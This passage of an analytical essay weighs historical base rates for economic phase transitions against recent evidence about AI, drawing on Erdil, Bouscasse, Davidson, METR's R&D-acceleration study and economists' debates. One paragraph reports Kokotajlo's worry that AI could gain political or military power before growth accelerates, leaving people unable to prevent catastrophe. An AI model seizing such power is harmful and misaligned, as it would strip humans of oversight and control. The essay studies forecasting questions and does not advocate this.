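The plagues between 1300 and 1450 halved the population and raised wages. The size of that rise gives an estimate of α, which measures how strongly wages respond to population. Any change in wages that population cannot explain must then come from productivity.

In 1630, England's population and wages were almost exactly the same as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, wages would have been higher. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

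This is better evidence for a sudden start than anything in the world data, because more than three centuries without growth are hard to reconcile with a curve that always rises. But the very slow growth that Kremer's figures imply for 1200 to 1500 falls within the paper's margin of error. England was also a small part of the world, so a supporter of steady acceleration could attribute its long stagnation to local bad luck. Other estimates also disagree. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, for example, estimate that British income per person rose slowly from 1270 onwards.

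Bouscasse and colleagues have kept the start date of 1600 through several revisions, but they have changed their growth rates. They put the first period's growth at 4% a decade in a 2021 draft and 3% in their 2023 draft. In the 2023 draft, they also moved the start of the faster period from 1810 to 1770.

The size of the second jump also depends on how one treats land. Steam power let people get energy from coal instead of fields and forests, so land became less important to production. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a much larger jump in productivity in 1810 if they don't allow for this. Once they do, they attribute much of the Industrial Revolution's faster output growth to the reduced need for land, which fits Garfinkel's suggestion that the change removed an old limit on growth.

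### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Erdil and Hanson assume that growth within a phase is exponential, so productivity should rise by about the same percentage each year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that it rises by the same amount each year. On a scale where US productivity was 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but after forty years productivity had doubled, so an increase of 0.025 was only 1.25% growth.

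A test of the two models used US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946. At each date, the models were scored on their forecasts of productivity ten years ahead, made from the data up to then. The results were inconclusive until about 1960. By 2022, the probability of the additive model was close to 1, even for someone who had strongly favoured the exponential model in 1890. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries studied, and the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger.

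The result counts against any model in which growth keeps accelerating, since even a constant growth rate predicts higher values than the data show. It isn't a direct test of Roodman's model, though, because world output also rises with population and capital. The paper also acknowledges that it couldn't rule out models that curve upwards less steeply than an exponential.

Additive growth still needs an occasional jump in the yearly increase. With US productivity set at 1 in 1890, the yearly increase was about 0.02 until the 1930s and had risen to about 0.07 by 1950. Both models' forecasts for the 1950s were therefore too low. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, used British income per person back to 1500 and found two earlier jumps, around 1650 and 1830. He connects these with the first and second industrial revolutions, and the jump of about 1930 with the spread of electricity.

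### How the doubling counts would change

Moving the start of industry from 1750 to 1600 only takes a fraction of a doubling from farming and adds it to industry, so Erdil's exponential forecast stays the same. It changes if the total number of doublings changes, or if the Industrial Revolution becomes several transitions. Each row below makes one change to Erdil's count and includes the agricultural revolution:

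| Reading of the record | Transitions | Doublings so far | Median further wait | Chance within two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's count | 2 | 26.4 | 10.9 doublings | 14% |
| No allowance for new goods | 2 | 24.4 | 10.1 doublings | 15% |
| Deevey's foragers, from 1 million BCE | 2 | 22.5 | 9.3 doublings | 16% |
| Deevey's foragers, from 200,000 BCE | 2 | 18.9 | 7.8 doublings | 18% |
| Industrial transitions in 1600 and 1810 | 3 | 26.4 | 6.9 doublings | 20% |
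| Industrial transitions in 1650, 1830 and 1930 | 4 | 26.4 | 5.0 doublings | 25% |

If growth accelerated smoothly, there are no transitions to count and this method gives no forecast at all.

The uncertainty about foragers matters less than how many transitions one counts. But the forecasts in the last two rows are for smaller events. When Jones and colleagues fitted the exponential model to US productivity, they found that growth rose only from about 1.5% to 2% a year after the 1930s, far short of the tripling that Erdil expects of a transition. The 25% chance is therefore for another change like that of 1930, not for another Industrial Revolution.

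Under additive growth, each doubling of productivity also takes twice as long as the last, so the wait between jumps is easier to measure in years than in doublings. At the postwar pace, US productivity would take about 120 years to double again. The jumps that Philippon dates came 180 and 100 years apart, and the last was about 96 years ago. With three jumps since 1500, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 41% chance of another within a century. Another jump would make growth faster for a while, but if growth stayed additive, its percentage rate would start falling again immediately.

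## Weighing the historical base rate against evidence about AI

None of the forecasts so far uses evidence about AI. Erdil meant the historical estimate as a base rate, a starting probability that other evidence could raise or lower. A 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, or about 40 years, is fairly low, but strong evidence could raise it substantially. In the essay for Metaculus, Erdil calculated how strong the evidence would have to be to do that.

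### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the transition comes within two doublings, divided by its probability if the transition comes later or never. A 14% chance is odds of 0.14/0.86, or about 0.16. Raising that to even odds (a 50% chance) takes a Bayes factor of 1/0.16, or about 6.

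The Pareto model gives a 5% chance of a transition, or odds of about 0.05, so evidence about AI would have to multiply the odds by about 20 to make them even. If phases have similar lengths, the chance is already 48% before the forecaster considers AI.

| Bayes factor | Starting from 5% (Pareto) | Starting from 14% (exponential) | Starting from 48% (similar phases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 8% | 32% |
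| 1 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| 6 | 24% | 49% | 85% |
| 20 | 51% | 77% | 95% |
| 100 | 84% | 94% | 99% |

Several weak pieces of evidence can be strong when combined, since three independent pieces with a factor of 2 each give a factor of 8. But evidence about AI is rarely independent. A record benchmark score and a jump in an AI company's revenue may both come from the same improved model, and multiplying their factors would count that model twice.

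Evidence can also support a transition without showing when it will happen. The exponential model gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings and 29% within five. Suppose AI would look much the same today whether the transition were one doubling away or four. Evidence from AI would then raise both probabilities in the same proportion. Even if it made a transition within five doublings almost certain, the chance of one within two would rise only to just under a half without further evidence about timing.

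Progress in AI makes only transitions caused by AI more likely. Erdil thinks that if a transition comes in the next hundred years or so, there is about a 65% chance that AI will cause it, so the 14% consists of 9% for AI and 5% for everything else. If a Bayes factor of 6 applies only to the 9%, the total rises to 41% instead of 49%, and the chance that AI would be the cause of a transition rises to more than 90%.

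Erdil chose 65% because no foreseeable technology other than AI seemed likely to transform the economy. A sector that takes over the economy has to grow fast and be able to keep growing fast, and AI research was the only serious candidate. The other 35% is mostly for technologies that nobody can foresee yet. This reasoning already uses the rapid growth of AI, so a forecaster who starts from 65% and then treats the same growth as evidence that a transition is near counts some of that evidence twice.

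### Erdil's judgement in 2022 and since

In 2022, Erdil thought the available evidence came "nowhere close" to a factor of 6. He thought the world looked most like one two to five doublings away from a transition, and found it hard to imagine transformative AI arriving without at least one more doubling.

This was fairly close to a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system by comparing it with brains and evolution. Karnofsky summarized the results as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. Erdil roughly agreed about which dates the evidence favoured, but called the probabilities extremely optimistic because they left out the low prior. With the exponential model as the prior, reaching 50% by 2055 requires a Bayes factor of about 8, and reaching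 80% by 2100 requires about 13. Erdil also doubted that AI systems performing well on difficult tasks would directly transform the world economy.

Erdil's forecasts have become shorter since then. In a November 2023 discussion, he expected AI to take about 40 years to be able to do any job that people can do remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, expected it in about a tenth of that time. When Erdil and Barnett compared their views on Epoch AI's podcast about a year and a half later, Erdil's figure was down to 30 years. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years. He gave Patel a similar answer, around 2045, in the interview *AGI is still 30 years away*. The drop from 30 years to 20 happened so quickly that it was probably partly because people aren't firmly committed to such numbers.

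Erdil told Barnett that his median was about 35 years until economic growth stays above 5% for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Erdil also recalled that before he knew much about AI, he might have used only the outside view and put the median for 30% growth at about 200 years. That is close to the exponential model's median of 220 years for a transition.

A median of 35 years is about 1.75 doublings, and the exponential model gives a 12% chance of a transition within that time. Raising that to 50% takes a Bayes factor of about 7, which is more than the factor Erdil found implausible in 2022. The comparison is rough, because 5% growth is much easier to reach than a transition and would have had a higher base rate. Still, he seems to have accepted much of the update he once rejected.

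Barnett asked why Erdil didn't shorten his forecast further. If each new development shortens it, Erdil should expect the next one to do the same and adjust now. This is a fair point about Bayesian reasoning, since a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next update has not yet used all the evidence. Erdil replied that he hadn't updated often enough to show a bias.

### What evidence has arrived

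World output is still growing at its trend rate of 3% to 3.5% a year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds no large effect of AI on GDP or employment. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that those who predicted rapid progress in AI were right, and finds that this makes the lack of disruption even more puzzling.

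The income of AI companies has changed much more. This evidence moved Erdil most, because he thought it more objective than scores in mathematics or programming. In 2023, he had guessed that the leading companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year within ten years. By the time of the podcast, he expected this in 2028 or 2029. According to Todd, Anthropic and OpenAI reached a combined $100 billion a year in July 2026, and by September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was earning about $65 billion a year on its own.

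This is less than 0.1% of world output, so even very fast growth in AI revenue hardly affects the total yet. OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year when Erdil and Barnett spoke. If the combined $100 billion kept tripling, it would pass 1% of world output in a little over two years. Barnett pointed out that large companies usually find it much harder to grow than small ones, and most sectors that triple for a few years don't go on to transform the economy. But a sector that did transform it would have to go through a period of growth like this first, so the revenue growth is modest evidence for a nearer transition.

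Progress in AI research is another possible early sign. If AI systems can do researchers' work, better AI leads to more research and so to still better AI, which might restore the feedback loop that slower population growth broke. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, looked for this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), studying the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees.

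METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively estimated that help from AI explained about 80% of the current acceleration.

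There are good reasons to be careful with the figure. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are probably easier for AI than most paid work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

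Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. Unless the employees greatly overestimated the help they got, something other than their own speed must have been limiting progress.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. It also reports that an internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, a difference that was not statistically significant.

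The two results are closer than they look. Google's index was rising about 30% faster than before, close to METR's figure of 1.4 for the analysis that includes other companies. Google had too little data to tell such a change from chance. At the end of November, Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains partly to AI systems that help develop their successors. This fits poorly with the October report, which attributed the new model's strength to more investment and computing power.

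AI still can't do the whole job of a researcher. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This version of the test used only one paper, so it is a weak measure of general research ability. But it does suggest that the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI assisting researchers, who still did much of the important work.

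How much METR's finding changes someone's forecast depends on what they already expected. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that the finding moved many people towards shorter forecasts. Mowshowitz had already expected something similar and made only minor changes. The finding's effect on Erdil's calculation depends on how often AI research would speed up like this in worlds where the economy doesn't change phase for another 40 years. It could happen in many of them, if AI turned out to be very good at improving AI but much worse at running factories, hospitals and building sites.

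### Who underestimated AI

Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

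The largest error was in forecasting new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports more accurate forecasts. The median forecast in its survey was a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on programming and computer use, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity. AI progress therefore seems somewhat predictable, though most of the large errors were underestimates.

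This record is a good reason to distrust inside views that rely on AI improving slowly, but it isn't direct evidence about economic growth. Most of the forecasters who underestimated AI also correctly expected it to have little effect on output by now. Todd's results are therefore evidence about when AI will have certain abilities, but the size of the Bayes factor also depends on how those abilities affect the economy.

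Erdil's doubts in 2025 were mostly about that second step. He told Barnett that AI had improved enormously at mathematics, but much less at carrying out long plans and adapting them when circumstances change. Few people prove theorems for a living, while almost every job requires planning and adapting. Erdil and Barnett also argued that skills nearly everyone has, such as handling objects, may be the hardest to automate because they have been improved by evolution for so long.

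AI has since progressed on longer tasks. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task would take a person. Todd reports that most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. Software is still an unusually favourable case, but this result answers more of Erdil's objection than another success in mathematics would.

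### Why steady growth is weak evidence

Steady growth is only weak evidence against a near transition, because by Erdil's rule of half a doubling, a transition shows up in growth figures at most about ten years ahead. Suppose a transition comes within the next 40 years, with equal probability in each year, and becomes visible ten years ahead. Then there is a three in four chance that today's figures show no sign of it. If no transition is near, they would almost certainly show no sign of one. Steady growth therefore has a Bayes factor of about 0.75, which lowers the chance of a transition within two doublings only from 14% to 11%.

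The same figures are much stronger evidence against a transition in the next few years. The exponential model gives about a 4% chance of a transition within ten years. If warning signs appear five years ahead, they should already be visible in half of those cases, so their absence lowers the chance to about 2%. If they always appeared ten years ahead, steady growth would rule out a transition in the next decade. Erdil's rule is therefore a reason to keep a mid-century forecast despite today's growth figures, but not a forecast for 2030.

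Kokotajlo argues that the warning could be shorter still, because growth is a delayed effect of what AI can do. Companies would first have to design new products and robots, test them and build factories. The first capable systems might also be too expensive to use widely, or governments might keep them for themselves. Kokotajlo compares using output to forecast AI with extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

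His main concern is when people will lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, rather than when growth will speed up. He thinks the loss could easily come first, since winning political or military power might take less time than transforming the world economy. His example is European empires, which ruled most of the Americas by 1700, when world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity.

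One reader replied that the signs were visible in Britain. Its population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even the first rate was fast for the time. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. Anyone watching for the next transition should therefore look at the leading economies before world output.

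Kokotajlo's argument for a delay between AI and economic growth is convincing. But if the delay can be any length, no period of ordinary growth will count against the forecast, so a forecaster who relies on it ought to say how long it could last.

### Are two transitions a reference class?

All of these calculations start from a base rate, which some critics think doesn't exist. In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of past jumps in growth, arguing that outside views work when the cases have similar causes, as when students finish their theses late for much the same reasons. But farming and industry had different causes, and AI would have different causes again.

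In 2021, Kokotajlo suggested that people stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people had begun to use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Evidence that the original method works doesn't automatically apply to the others. In these terms, Hanson and Erdil use a reference class, while Roodman extrapolates a trend.

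A reader of Erdil's essay objected that two transitions are too few to establish a curve. The reader also argued that the word "phase" implies a common mechanism, when farming and industry may have had little to do with each other. Erdil agreed that the essay alone didn't justify the word, but replied that every forecast needs some model and that steady growth is also a model. Economists often assume that technology advances at a constant rate, which Erdil thinks the last few thousand years clearly refute.

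This is a good answer to anyone who treats 3% growth as the neutral assumption, but it gives less support to the figure of 14%. A forecaster who can't choose between the Pareto model, the exponential model and phases of similar length could weight the three equally. The chance of a transition within two doublings would then be 22%, and a Bayes factor of 3.5 would raise it to even odds.

Another reader thought what we can observe about AI should easily outweigh such a weak prior. On this view, the long record matters mainly because it supports the theory that population and technology speed each other up, which implies that AI could have the same effect by replacing workers. Erdil disagreed that the record supports this theory. He believed population matters to growth, but mostly for other reasons.

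Moving to the record of AI itself doesn't remove the problem of choosing a reference class. In the interview with Patel, the participants discussed several ways to extrapolate from it:

- The share of the economy that AI has automated is very small. Erdil said that extrapolating it, as Hanson likes to do, gives a wait of centuries, though Erdil rejects that conclusion.
- Tamay Besiroglu, who had founded a company with Erdil to automate work, counted major new abilities such as playing games, using language and reasoning. One had appeared about every three years, while training compute grew about a thousandfold. He thought several more might be necessary, and that compute could grow only another thousand to ten thousand times before it took up a significant share of world output.
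- Patel pointed out that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every seven months. On that trend, it would reach tasks that take a person a month or even a year by 2030.

These trends describe the same technology, but extrapolating them gives estimates for full automation that range from a few years to several centuries away. More data has made each trend easier to measure, but the forecaster still has to decide which one matters for the economy.

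### How economists use the growth record

Economists disagree about AI and growth partly because they weigh periods of history differently. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that it couldn't, but the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years is evidence that such growth is possible.

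He would give both trends some weight, relying more on the recent one for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the long record for longer periods. He thinks that without a deeper explanation of past accelerations, it would be as wrong to rule out another as to expect one confidently.

Davidson illustrates the long trend with three dates. World growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts growth of 30% within a few decades. But the interval between these dates shrank by a factor of roughly 13, from about 6,400 years to about 500. If the next interval had shrunk by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% by about 1940. It did not, so this method has already failed once, as have other methods that extrapolate shrinking intervals.

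Davidson's main argument is therefore about causes. If AI could replace workers in both production and research, the old feedback between population and ideas could start again, with AI systems in place of people. Using the record this way avoids the problem of counting transitions, but the forecast then depends on whether the theory is right and how completely AI can replace people. Davidson concludes that explosive growth is plausible by 2100 but far from certain. He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly.

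The experts in the survey he cites were much more sceptical. Their average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every one of them gave at least a 90% chance that growth would be below 5%. But the survey had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, with nothing about earlier accelerations or AI, so the result shows what economists expect if the twentieth century is their reference class. They also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

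Davidson also considers the objection, reasonable in 2021, that no part of the economy was growing explosively. AI revenue has since grown several times faster than 30% a year, although from a small base.

In *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy debated what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for a decade or more. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

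Besiroglu argued that accelerations of this size are almost normal in the long run of history, since farming and industry each brought one. He added that several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. Clancy accepted these precedents, but noted that a sudden supply of intelligence caused none of them. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed daily life without visibly changing the growth rate in America, where income per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century.

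To explain this, Clancy used a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In this model, inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them necessary. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, so that people can concentrate on the rest, while each task becomes 1% harder. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. If machines suddenly took over half of the tasks, twice as many people could work on each remaining one, and progress would take half the time. For progress to become ten times as fast, machines would have to do 90% of the tasks.

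On this account, we should expect a century of steady automation to produce steady growth. The past century's steady growth is therefore evidence against explosive growth only if AI automates work at about the old pace. Besiroglu thinks AI will do so much faster. Earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere, but an AI system that could do everything a person can would replace many tasks at once. Clancy replied that people have always had strong incentives to automate whatever was slowing the economy down, and growth still didn't rise.

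Besiroglu put the chance of such AI this century at about 80%. Multiplying this by his 65% gives a 52% chance of explosive growth by 2100. Using Clancy's 10% to 20% instead gives 8% to 16%. At the time of their 2023 debate, Erdil's exponential model implied about a 24% chance of a transition by 2100. Besiroglu's figure is well above this historical base rate and Clancy's is below it, though both were forecasting faster growth than the 10% that Erdil counts as a transition. Moll and Imas's estimate of 4% to 5% growth is closer to Clancy's position.
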